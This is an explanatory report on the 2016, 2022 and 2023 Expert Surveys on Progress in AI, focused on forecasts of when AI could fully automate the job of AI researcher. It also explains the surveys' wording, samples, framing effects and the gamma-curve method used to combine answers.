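# When Could AI Do the Jobs of AI Researchers and Programmers? The Expert Surveys on Progress in AI of 2016, 2022 and 2023

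## What the surveys asked about the job of AI researcher

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), researchers who publish at leading machine learning venues estimated when machines will reach various abilities. AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, ran the survey with outside collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, some of the respondents estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be fully automated. They expected their own job to be automated last, and in 2016 they expected this to happen decades after the automation of surgeons. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported median estimates of 31 to 46 years for surgeons and 80 to 124 years for AI researchers, depending on the region where respondents had studied as undergraduates.

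AI Impacts worked with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and political scientists at Yale on the 2016 survey, which ran from May 3 to June 28. Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the next one from June 12 to August 3, 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). A larger team, with members from the universities of Bonn and Oxford, ran the third in October 2023. AI Impacts kept most questions identical so that readers could compare answers across years. Another group, led by Baobao Zhang, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 but reworded many questions, so AI Impacts regards much of that group's data as not directly comparable.

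The date for AI researcher has a significance that the dates for the other three jobs lack. All three editions presented some respondents with the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, each improvement in AI will speed up further progress, including progress in AI itself. By that argument, automating AI research could bring the automation of everything else closer.

### What "fully automatable" means

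Respondents read a definition before they saw any of the jobs. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* defines a job as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore any aspects of a job for which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. The definition ended with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

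"Unaided" is the hardest requirement here for machines to meet in a job like AI researcher. The questionnaire contains no explanation of the word, but in its ordinary sense it means that the machines must work without human help. A tool that makes a researcher ten times as productive does not make the job fully automatable if the researcher still has to steer it.

Machines must also do the work both better and more cheaply, so equal quality at a lower price is not enough. The definition leaves open which human workers set the standard. A respondent who had a new doctoral student in mind could reasonably give a much earlier date than one thinking of the leading figures in the field. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom was more specific, defining advanced AI as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues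 started from that definition for the 2016 survey and deliberately made it stricter, but their version did not mention a typical human.

The jury clause excludes cases where a machine fails only because it is not a person. For example, a machine might weigh evidence better than any juror and still not be accepted on a jury. Little in AI research seems to fall under this clause. One possible exception is rating a chatbot's answers in a study of human preferences, because the study needs human opinions.

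The instruction about feasibility means that respondents should estimate when machines could do the job, regardless of whether employers would choose to use them. Laws, habits, or a laboratory's loyalty to its staff may keep people in work long after that date.

A researcher might cost her laboratory $300,000 a year. She picks a question, designs experiments, writes and runs the code, interprets the results and writes the paper.

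- The laboratory buys a system that writes and runs all her code, and she now publishes four papers a year instead of one. Her job is not fully automatable, because she still chooses the questions and judges the results.
- A later system does everything she does, and does it better, but uses $2 million of computing a year. Her job is still not fully automatable, because the machine costs more than she does.
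- The computing bill falls to $100,000. If the same holds for AI researchers generally, the occupation is now fully automatable, even if every laboratory in the world keeps its staff.

The questions were about "present-day occupations", so respondents in 2016 and 2023 were estimating when the job as it existed in the year of their survey could be fully automated. If machines take over part of the work and researchers move on to something else, the old job could become fully automatable while people with the same title still have work to do. The questionnaires contain no guidance on how to treat that case.

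### The order of the questions

The job questions were in one block. After the definition, respondents saw a grid with three empty cells in each row and a row for each of the four jobs, in this order: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.

Respondents then wrote in an existing occupation that they expected to be "among the final ones to be fully automatable", with a reminder to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and gave three numbers for that job too. Last, they gave three numbers for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which all occupations are fully automatable. A complete set of answers therefore consisted of one job title and eighteen numbers. In 2016, some randomly chosen respondents also got an optional box for comments on how they had interpreted the questions, and others got one for the considerations behind their answers.

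The printed questionnaires of 2016 and 2022 list the four jobs in the same order in both versions of the grid, and neither shows any shuffling of the rows. This is good evidence that the order was fixed, but it is not conclusive, because the 2016 printout contains only part of the randomization logic and the 2022 export does not preserve the survey's flow. If the order was fixed, every respondent considered three other jobs before AI researcher, which may have influenced the answers.

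The wording of the job questions did not change between 2016 and 2022. The 2016 printout and the questionnaire that AI Impacts exported in August 2022 contain, word for word, the same definition, the same four jobs, the same write-in question and the same definition of FAOL. Other parts of the survey did change. For example, a question about the cost of computing hardware referred to "the last 10 years" in 2016 and to "the last n years" in 2022.

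AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions some changes to the order and flow of the questions, but the job block seems to have kept the same structure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the same definition, lists the four jobs in the same order, and describes the same sequence from the named jobs to the write-in job and then FAOL.

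### Two ways of asking for a date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts collected these pairs in two ways.

In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimated how many years would pass before there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the job was fully automatable. The questionnaire described these as a small chance, a roughly even chance and a high chance.

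In the fixed-years framing of the job questions, respondents gave the probability that the job would be fully automatable within 10, 20 and 50 years.

Both framings sample the same curve, which shows the probability that the event will have happened by a given time. Suppose a respondent believes that AI researcher has a 10% chance of being fully automatable within 15 years, a 50% chance within 60 years and a 90% chance within 200 years. Under fixed probabilities she writes 15, 60 and 200. Under fixed years she might write 5%, 15% and 45%. Readers usually want the 60-year figure, but analysts have to infer it from the shape of the curve in her second set of answers, because the fixed-years questions about jobs stop at 50 years. This matters a good deal for AI researcher but little for truck driver, which most respondents expected to be automatable fairly soon.

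In all three editions, respondents in the fixed-years group gave systematically later dates, although a perfectly consistent respondent would express the same beliefs in either framing. In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one framing and, to avoid confusion, used it throughout that respondent's survey.

Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 survey gives the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50, but the questionnaire has 10, 20 and 50 for the job questions.

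### All jobs and all tasks

Other respondents answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead of the job block. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do "every task", rather than every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers. The jury clause and the instruction about feasibility apply here too.

| What respondents dated | Fixed-probabilities framing | Fixed-years framing | Instruction to assume that science continues |
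|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four named jobs | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | No |
| Write-in last job | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | No |
| FAOL | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | No |
| HLMI | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | Yes |

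The 40-year figure in the HLMI row began as a mistake in an earlier edition, and Grace and colleagues kept it in 2023 for consistency.

AI researcher is an occupation, so by definition FAOL cannot arrive before machines can do that job. The job also consists of tasks, so HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, seems to leave nothing in it for a human to do. On this reading, the date for AI researcher should be no later than either the HLMI date or the FAOL date.

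In every edition, however, the forecast for FAOL came more than sixty years after the forecast for HLMI. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. In the preprint of the 2023 paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write that they do not know the reason, but offer several possibilities. Respondents may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. They may also take full automation to mean that employers have actually adopted the machines, despite the instruction to the contrary. If some did, their dates for AI researcher would also be dates for when researchers are replaced, which could be much later than when replacement becomes possible.

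Another possible reason, shown in the last column of the table, is that only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents to the job questions could allow for a war, an economic collapse or some other event that halts research, and give later dates as a result. Anyone who saw a one-in-five chance of a permanent halt before machines could do the job could not consistently give any date for a 90% chance. The omission is a particular problem for the AI researcher question, because machines that can do AI research will arrive only if AI research continues until then.

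### No programmers, and no definition of an AI researcher

Each edition named the same four jobs, and none of them was software developer or programmer. AI researcher was the only one that involves writing software. A separate part of the survey covered programming by asking respondents when AI would be able to do individual tasks, such as writing a simple sorting algorithm in Python. Respondents could also have written in a programming job, but only as an example of a job that would be among the last to be automated. The surveys therefore produced no forecast for programmers, and the forecast for AI researchers does not stand in for one.

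The questionnaires also don't define "AI researcher". The row for that job gives only the title, while some of the task questions are a paragraph long. The one about the computer game StarCraft 2, for example, lists four features that make the game hard, including that players see only part of the action and must plan well ahead.

Respondents had to fill in the rest from their own experience, and people with the same title do different work. An AI researcher could be a professor who proves theorems about learning algorithms, a doctoral student who runs experiments for someone else's project, or an employee of a large company who mostly works on code. Some respondents may have counted all of that engineering as part of the job. Others may have thought mainly of the hardest part, having new ideas, and given a date for that. The answers are only numbers, so there is no way to tell which reading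 a respondent used.

The question may also have been harder to answer than most. In 2023, respondents skipped the fixed-probabilities version of the AI researcher question more often than any other question in the survey, Grace and colleagues report. Even so, 90.3% of those who saw it answered, compared with an average of 96% across the survey's main questions.

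## Who answered

AI Impacts and its collaborators invited only people who had recently published at a leading machine learning venue. For the first survey, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML conferences, and 352 of them responded (21%). The invitation offered a financial reward but did not mention the survey's content or goals, because the team wanted to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on the subject.

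The 2022 edition went to authors from the 2021 conferences. AI Impacts split these authors at random between its own survey and another group's. It contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses (17%). Of those who responded, 536 (73%) finished the survey.

In 2023 the team added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to the original two venues. It collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of those addresses worked. Grace and colleagues report that 2,778 people responded (15%) and that 95% of them finished. Another 492 opened the survey and left without answering anything.

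Before the main mailing, the team offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The response rate was substantially higher in the group offered money, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes. The emails described its topic only as "the future of AI progress", but they also linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could easily find out more.

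These response rates are ordinary for surveys of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But with a 15% response rate, the views of the 85% who did not respond are unknown.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors from | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | Six venues, 2022 |
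| People contacted | 1,634 | About 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| FAOL answers as a share of responses | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| FAOL answers as a share of people contacted | 5.9% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

### How few people answered the job questions

To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random subset of the questions, and most respondents got the one on HLMI instead of the ones on jobs. The best published guide to how many people got the job questions is the number who answered the last one in the block, on FAOL, which was 97 in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023. The 2016 figure, unlike the other two, includes answers that the team may later have discarded as invalid.

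The text of the survey papers does not include the number of people who gave dates for AI researcher, but for 2023 the team posted a separate file with the number who saw and answered each question. The AI researcher count should be close to the FAOL count because the same people went through the whole block. The two may differ because respondents could skip questions and the analysts removed incomplete or contradictory answers question by question.

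Each group was then split by framing. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that half of the respondents got the fixed-probabilities framing and half got the fixed-years framing. That leaves roughly 50 people per framing in 2016, 100 in 2022 and nearly 400 in 2023.

Regional figures come from even fewer people. About a quarter of the 2016 respondents had studied in North America as undergraduates. If the job questions went to a typical mix of respondents, the North American estimate of 124 years for AI researcher came from about 25 people.

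The team assigned the questions at random, so the small size of these groups should not bias the dates earlier or later, but it does make them less precise, especially in 2016.

### Who did not respond

A more serious problem would arise if the researchers who ignored the invitation had different expectations from those who accepted it. Nobody knows what the nonrespondents would have answered, but all three research teams compared them with the respondents on traits the teams could look up.

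For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to compare 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. (The main count has only 352 respondents, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Respondents were less established. They averaged 2,740.5 citations, compared with 4,528.0 for non-respondents, and 8.6 years since starting their doctorates, compared with 11.1. Women made up 5.4% of respondents and 10.0% of non-respondents.

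Grace and colleagues call these differences small and conclude that the traits they measured did not cause a large bias. A 40% gap in average citations does not seem small. Better evidence for their conclusion is that neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents to the same survey expected HLMI. However, they report no such test for the dates respondents gave for AI doing the job of an AI researcher.

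The 2016 respondents were also mostly academics: 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry. The figures total more than 100%, presumably because some people worked in both. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found that respondents to their 2019 survey were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. Respondents also had lower scores on the h-index, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite the work.

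In 2023 the team compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was again between industry and academia. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, people in industry responded at 61% of the base rate, women at 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69% and people in Asia at 84%. The overall response rate was 15%, so about 9% of the industry researchers responded.

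The journal version gives the first two figures as a different ratio. In that version, industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. The difference matters little here. With the journal version's ratio, the response rate in industry comes to just under 10%.

The shortage of industry researchers matters more for the job of AI researcher than for the other three. Large companies train many of the most capable AI systems, and their employees may see what a system can do months before outsiders. They may also read the undefined title "AI researcher" differently. The surveys offer little evidence on whether they would have given earlier dates. In 2023 most of the traits the team checked, which included working in industry, had no statistically significant association with views on HLMI, but the published comparisons do not cover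 the dates for AI researcher. The surveys also invited only published authors, which excluded anyone whose employer keeps all of their work secret, and comparing respondents with non-respondents cannot detect that omission.

The shortage of respondents in Asia probably had little effect on the HLMI forecast. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so by a rough calculation, including the missing people would move the overall date by about a year at most. For the job of AI researcher, even the direction of the correction is unclear, since in 2016 people who had studied in Europe gave the earliest dates.

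The survey may also have attracted people with a special interest in the future of AI. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that committed partisans were not a large part of the sample. But counting only the top category understates respondents' interest. On social impacts, 1,113 people had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 621 who had thought "a little" or "very little". Such interest is to be expected among AI researchers and does not make them partisans, but nobody knows whether the non-respondents had thought about the subject as much.

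### The question people skipped most

About 400 people saw the fixed-probabilities version of the AI researcher question in 2023, and 90.3% of them answered it, so about 40 left it blank.

Respondents may have skipped the AI researcher row because they found it unusually hard to predict when AI could do their own job. The skip rate isn't enough to confirm this, because the row was also the last in its grid and some people may have stopped before the end. Tiredness is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because people skipped the FAOL question less often even though it came later in the block.

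The framing may also have contributed to the blank answers. A respondent who doubts that machines will ever be able to do AI research can write 0% three times in the fixed-years framing. In the fixed-probabilities framing, she has to say how many years will pass before there is a 90% chance, and she may well leave the row empty. The analysts accepted "never" as an answer, but the question does not mention that option. If many of the blanks came from such respondents, the recorded answers are somewhat too early.

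This error is limited. If everyone who skipped the question would have given a later date than the median answer, the true median would lie at about the 55th percentile of the recorded answers (50 / 90.3 ≈ 0.55). If they would all have given earlier dates, it would lie at about the 45th. Skipped answers could therefore move the median date only a little, unless the answers near the middle were far apart. The much larger number of people who never opened the survey could cause a much larger error.

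### Repeat participants and new venues

Some of the 2022 respondents had already taken part in the 2016 survey or the one by Zhang's group. AI Impacts gave them a slightly longer questionnaire that repeated their earlier questions instead of using a new random set. Someone who had estimated in 2016 when AI could do the four jobs was therefore asked to estimate this again. AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed either earlier survey, including people who had not published at the 2021 conferences, to form what it called a "matched panel".

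A panel of this kind shows whether the same people have changed their minds, whereas a change in the average date between surveys of different people may reflect a change in the sample. But it is difficult to keep enough respondents. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016. Only 84 replied, and the team could match just 49 of them to their earlier answers. The combined date for HLMI among those 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the shift was not statistically significant.

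The four venues added in 2023 could have made that survey harder to compare with the earlier ones by bringing in people with different views. About 58% of the people who opened the survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues compared this group's forecasts with those of people from the added venues. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance that AI could do the job of AI researcher differed by only 0.41 years, or about five months. Their dates for FAOL differed by 6.3 years, which is still modest for an event that respondents placed about 93 years away.

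The near-perfect match on AI researcher must be partly luck, since groups of a few hundred people with widely varying opinions would often differ by several years by chance. Still, nothing in the comparison suggests that the added venues caused the change in forecasts between 2022 and 2023.

All six venues publish mainly technical AI research, and the 2016 sample was narrower, covering machine learning rather than all of AI. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues compared their results with those of Toby Walsh, who had put a nearly identical HLMI question to a wider range of experts in 2017. The median date was 2057 among the machine learning researchers, 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists. Technical specialty therefore made little difference to the HLMI forecasts, but Walsh's results do not show whether it would have mattered for individual jobs.

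### What the respondents were experts in

The respondents knew one of the four jobs, AI researcher, from experience. They could say what the work involves from day to day and which parts machines already handled, and few of them could have done so for a surgeon's work. This is the best reason to take their dates for AI researcher seriously.

Forecasting a date also requires predicting how fast AI will improve over several decades, and researchers get little practice at that from publishing papers. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their longest-standing area of AI for five years, yet the questions covered the next fifty years and sometimes well beyond.

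Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political predictions, in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They are still hopeful because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been fairly regular over long periods, even when individual breakthroughs were unpredictable, and researchers may be able to use such trends. Averaging many people's predictions can also give a much better result than relying on one person.

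Averaging cancels out some errors when people make different mistakes, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the group shares. If nearly everyone in the field underestimates how quickly AI will improve, asking 774 people instead of 97 measures that belief more precisely but doesn't make it more accurate.

Because the survey questions were about feasibility, respondents did not need to predict hiring decisions or regulation. They did have to judge when machines would do the work more cheaply than people, which depends on the future price of computing and on researchers' salaries. AI researchers may know a good deal about the price of computing, but publishing at NeurIPS is no evidence that they can forecast either that price or salaries.

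## How three answers per person became one date

Because half of the respondents answered in years and half in probabilities, the researchers could not simply average the raw answers. They first turned each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every future year, and then averaged the curves. Grace and colleagues set out the method in their paper on the 2016 survey, and the later editions kept it:

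1. Take the three pairs of a year and a probability that one respondent gave for one job.
2. Find the gamma curve that comes closest to those three pairs.
3. Repeat this for every respondent, and average the probabilities from all the curves at each year.
4. Find the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

The averaged curve is the aggregate forecast. The 2016 paper calls the point where this curve reaches 50% a "median". AI Impacts explains in its notes on the paper that the word refers to the averaged curve, not the middle answer. The regional estimates of 80 to 124 years for the job of AI researcher are also 50% points on averaged curves.

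### The curve for each person

The gamma distribution is a common choice for waiting times, because it never goes below zero and has a long tail of late dates. Under this distribution, the probability that an event has happened by year x is

F(x) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] ∫₀ˣ tᵏ⁻¹ e^(−t/θ) dt

Here k is the shape, θ is the scale, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. If k is a whole number, the integral reduces to a sum that fits on a pocket calculator:

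F(x) = 1 − e^(−x/θ) × [1 + x/θ + (x/θ)²/2! + … + (x/θ)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

A whole-number shape k can also be read as the number of breakthroughs needed to automate a job. If the breakthroughs come one after another, each arriving at random after an average wait of θ years, then F(x) is the probability that all k have arrived by year x, and the average wait for the whole series is k × θ years.

The scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles the number of years to any given probability. The shape controls how the probability builds up. With a shape value of 1, the event is more likely in the first year than in any later one. With a higher shape value, the probability stays near zero for a while and then climbs more steeply, and the dates cluster more tightly around the average.

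A computer fits the curve by the method of least squares. It searches for the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the respondent's three probabilities and the curve's probabilities for the same years. A gamma curve has only these two adjustable numbers, so it usually misses some of the three points by a little.

### A worked example

AI Impacts published the 2016 survey's median answers about the job of AI researcher. The answers were 25, 50 and 100 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance in the fixed-probabilities framing. They were a 0%, 1% and 10% chance within 10, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-years framing. Two hypothetical respondents, Ana and Ben, gave exactly the first and second sets of answers, respectively.

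A gamma curve with a shape of 4 and a scale of 13.6 years fits Ana's answers closely. At year 50, for example, x/θ is 3.676, the sum in the square brackets is 19.72, and e^(−3.676) is 0.0253. The formula then gives 1 − 0.0253 × 19.72, or about 50%. A curve with a shape of 3 and a scale of 45.4 years fits Ben's answers well.

| Year | Ana's answer | Ana's curve | Ben's answer | Ben's curve | Average of the curves |
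|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 0.7% | 0% | 0.15% | 0.4% |
| 20 | | 6% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| 25 | 10% | 11% | | 2% | 7% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 73 | | 78% | | 22% | 50% |
| 100 | 90% | 93% | | 38% | 66% |
| 121 | | 98% | | 50% | 74% |

Ana's curve reaches 50% at year 50 and Ben's at about year 121. The averaged curve reaches 50% near year 73, well before the midpoint between their two dates (about year 86), because the method averages probabilities rather than dates. Ana gives a fairly high probability that machines will be able to do the job by year 73, and this offsets Ben's low one.

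Whole-number shapes keep this arithmetic simple. The exact least-squares curves reach 50% at about 51 and 119 years, and their average reaches 50% about a year later than the average in the table.

Year 73 is an illustration of the method, not a published forecast. The real aggregate combines the curves of everyone who answered, including those whose answers were far from the median. The published regional estimates are all later than year 73, probably in part because some respondents' curves barely rise for a century or more.

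### What the curve adds to the answers

Ben said nothing about any year after 50. His 50% point at year 121 comes from assuming that his probability keeps rising along a gamma curve, and other smooth curves fit his answers about equally well. A Weibull curve, another common choice for waiting times, gives 0.2%, 1% and 10% at the three years he considered but reaches 50% at about year 104. A lognormal curve gives 0.1%, 1% and 10% and reaches 50% at about year 154.

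This has little effect on the combined date. Replacing Ben's gamma curve with either alternative moves the crossing near year 73 by less than two years, because his probability at that point is between 20% and 25% on all three curves.

The assumption that Ben's probability rises smoothly matters more. He might think that AI research is unlikely to be automated in the first fifty years, but that the probability then rises quickly and reaches 50% by year 60. That fits all his answers, and it would bring the averaged date forward to before year 60. Without fitted curves, Ana's and Ben's answers show only that the average crosses 50% between year 50, when it is 30%, and year 100, when it must be at least 50%. The late dates for AI researcher therefore depend partly on the shape of the fitted curve.

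Some respondents gave even less information than Ben. A median answer of 0% within ten years means at least half of the fixed-years group wrote 0% in the first cell. Anyone who wrote 0% in all three cells might have been thinking of 60 years or of 6,000, because any curve that stays at 0% for the first fifty years fits those answers perfectly.

### How much the framing changed the answers

Ana's and Ben's answers are directly comparable at year 50, where she gives a 50% chance and he gives 10%. Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, the groups should have had similar beliefs, apart from random differences. The other 2016 questions allow the same comparison, using a year for which both groups' median answers give a probability.

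| Question in 2016 | Years ahead | Chance in the fixed-probabilities framing | Chance in the fixed-years framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Write-in last job | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |

The fixed-years group gave the lower probability in every row except truck drivers at ten years, where both groups gave 50%. By year 20, their answers for truck drivers differed.

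In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away in the fixed-years group. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a re-analysis of the 2023 data, shows a similar gap for the job of retail salesperson. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance by then. AI Impacts had already seen this framing effect when testing the questions on paid online workers, so it is not limited to AI researchers.

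One possible explanation is that asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests it eventually will, whereas the fixed-years question makes it easy to write a very small number. The surveys did not test this or any other explanation.

Earlier surveys about HLMI fixed the probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting have often fixed the years. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in that literature on which framing produces more accurate forecasts, so they gave the two equal weight. Equal weighting is reasonable without such guidance, but if one framing reflects what respondents believe, averaging in the other moves the result away from their beliefs.

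The weighting greatly affects the date for AI researcher. The example would give year 50 with only people like Ana, and about year 121 with only people like Ben. The first results AI Impacts published from the 2022 survey have the same problem. For the job questions, they cover only the fixed-years answers, because the team had not yet combined the framings.

In the 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues treat framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They argue that if a seemingly unimportant difference in wording changes the answers a lot, even the aggregate answer to any one question is not an accurate guide.

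### Cleaning the answers

Before fitting the curves, the analysts removed answers they could not interpret. Grace and colleagues list the exclusions for 2022 and 2023, counting all questions about dates together, including those on individual tasks.

| Reason for removing an answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fell as the years increased | 92 | 555 |
| Probabilities added up to 100%, and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere | 27 | 117 |
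| No numeric probability | 6 | 21 |
| No numeric year | 15 | 95 |
| Incomplete | 79 | 568 |
| Answers before cleaning | 5,218 | 17,793 |

If no answer counts under two headings, the analysts removed about 4% of the answers in 2022 and 8% in 2023.

The probability of an event cannot fall as the period gets longer, because an event that has happened within 10 years has also happened within 20. A respondent who wrote 50%, 30% and 20% for 10, 20 and 50 years had probably divided 100% among the first ten years, the next ten, and the thirty after that. Someone with the same misunderstanding could have written 20%, 30% and 50%, which looks like a valid answer. The analysts removed these valid-looking answers only when the same person had visibly made the mistake on another question.

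The data probably still include some answers from people who misread the question, and these make the forecasts too late. A person who gave 20%, 30% and 50% as the separate chances for each period believed that the total chance would be 20% after 10 years, 50% after 20 and 100% after 50. The curve fitted to those answers would reach 50% at around year 50 instead of year 20. Such misreadings are unlikely to explain much of the late date for AI researcher, because the typical fixed-years answers to that question add up to far less than 100%.

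In 2023 the analysts replaced answers such as "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years. In 2022 they used the largest number of years any other respondent gave. Omitting these answers would have biased the forecast by excluding the most skeptical people. Grace and colleagues report that the exact size of the substitute did not affect their analysis. This makes sense when the method averages probabilities, because a curve that starts to rise after a million years is as flat over the next few centuries as one that starts to rise after a hundred million.

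The substitute for "never" would greatly affect the result if the method averaged years. For FAOL in 2023, the median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years, but Adamczewski calculates that the mean was about 784,000 years. Three answers of "never" among nearly 400 would be enough to produce a mean that large.

People who answer "never" still make the aggregate forecast later. If the curves of 5% of respondents stay at zero, the averaged curve reaches 50% only when the other curves average almost 53%.

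Some people wrote a calendar year instead of a number of years, so the analysts treated any number between 2000 and 3000 as a date and subtracted the year of the survey. In the 2023 survey, an answer of 2033 became 10 years. This rule would also have turned a forecast of 2,500 years into 477 years, but such forecasts were presumably rare.

Small decisions of this kind can move a published date slightly. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's 50% date for HLMI as 2059. It became 2060 after what Grace and colleagues describe as small changes to the code and improvements to the data cleaning.

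### Objections to the gamma curve

AI Impacts (2024) published Adamczewski's re-analysis on its site and plans to use the new code for future editions of the survey. Adamczewski objects that a gamma curve generally cannot match all three of a respondent's points, so fitting one changes the person's stated beliefs even where they are known exactly. The respondents never saw the curves, and the survey papers did not justify the choice of the gamma distribution.

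Most of the fits are acceptable, but more than 15% are extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance was 99.98% on the fitted curve. This reduced the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%.

Adamczewski traces these failures to measuring error by squared gaps between probabilities. That measure treats a step from 50% to 55% as equal to one from 94% to 99%, although the second cuts the chance of a longer wait from 6% to 1%. A fit can therefore score well by matching two points and missing the third. Adamczewski recommends log loss, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily.

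In the worst of Adamczewski's fixed-probabilities examples, the badly matched point was always the 10% or the 90% point, never the 50% point. This is reassuring about the 50% date, which is the one people usually quote, at least for the half of the sample that gave that date directly.

These problems have little effect on the aggregate forecast. Adamczewski tried log loss, Weibull curves, a generalized gamma distribution and flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, and none of them changed the aggregate much. Readers can try other combinations with the code and data Adamczewski posted on GitHub (tadamcz, *espai*), which offer five families of curves and five ways of averaging.

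These tests do not solve the problem with Ben's answers, however. A flexible curve can match his 0%, 1% and 10% exactly, but it still has to continue past year 50 without any information from him.

### Objections to the averaging

The choice of average matters more than the choice of curve. Grace and colleagues took the mean of the probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski used the median. If three respondents give chances of 1%, 5% and 90% for some year, the mean is 32% and the median is 5%.

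Adamczewski finds that the median curve is lower than the mean curve in the early years and higher in the later ones. This holds for FAOL, HLMI and all four jobs, including AI researcher. A few people who expect automation soon pull the mean up at first, and a few who expect it very late, or never, hold it down later. In the 2023 survey, the mean curve for FAOL does not reach 80% until the year 2843.

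Another weakness of the mean is that it barely changes when a small probability becomes a tiny one. If one forecaster says 10% and another lowers their estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which would fall from about 3.2% to 1.0%. But it doesn't work on the survey data, because a single curve at exactly 0% or 100% determines the whole result, and many respondents' curves are indistinguishable from those values.

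Adamczewski calls the ordinary mean a reasonable option and has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. The median's main appeal is that the median of the probabilities and the median of the years give the same curve.

No method of averaging can create agreement among respondents who disagree. In the worked example, the averaged curve gives 50% at year 73, but Ana's probability is 78% and Ben's is 22%. The real answers on FAOL are even more divided. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski finds one large group of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%.

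## The forecasts for AI researcher and how far they spread

In every edition, AI researcher had the latest 50% date of the four named jobs, and only FAOL had a later one. The table shows when each aggregate forecast reaches 50%.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | Mid-2030s | About 2035 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Later than in 2023 | Early to mid-2030s |
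| Surgeon | 2053 | Up to 13 years later than in 2023 | After 2053 |
| AI researcher | Roughly 2115 | Between about 2065 and 2115 | Between about 2055 and 2100 |
| Write-in last job | No aggregate date | No aggregate date | No aggregate date |
| FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

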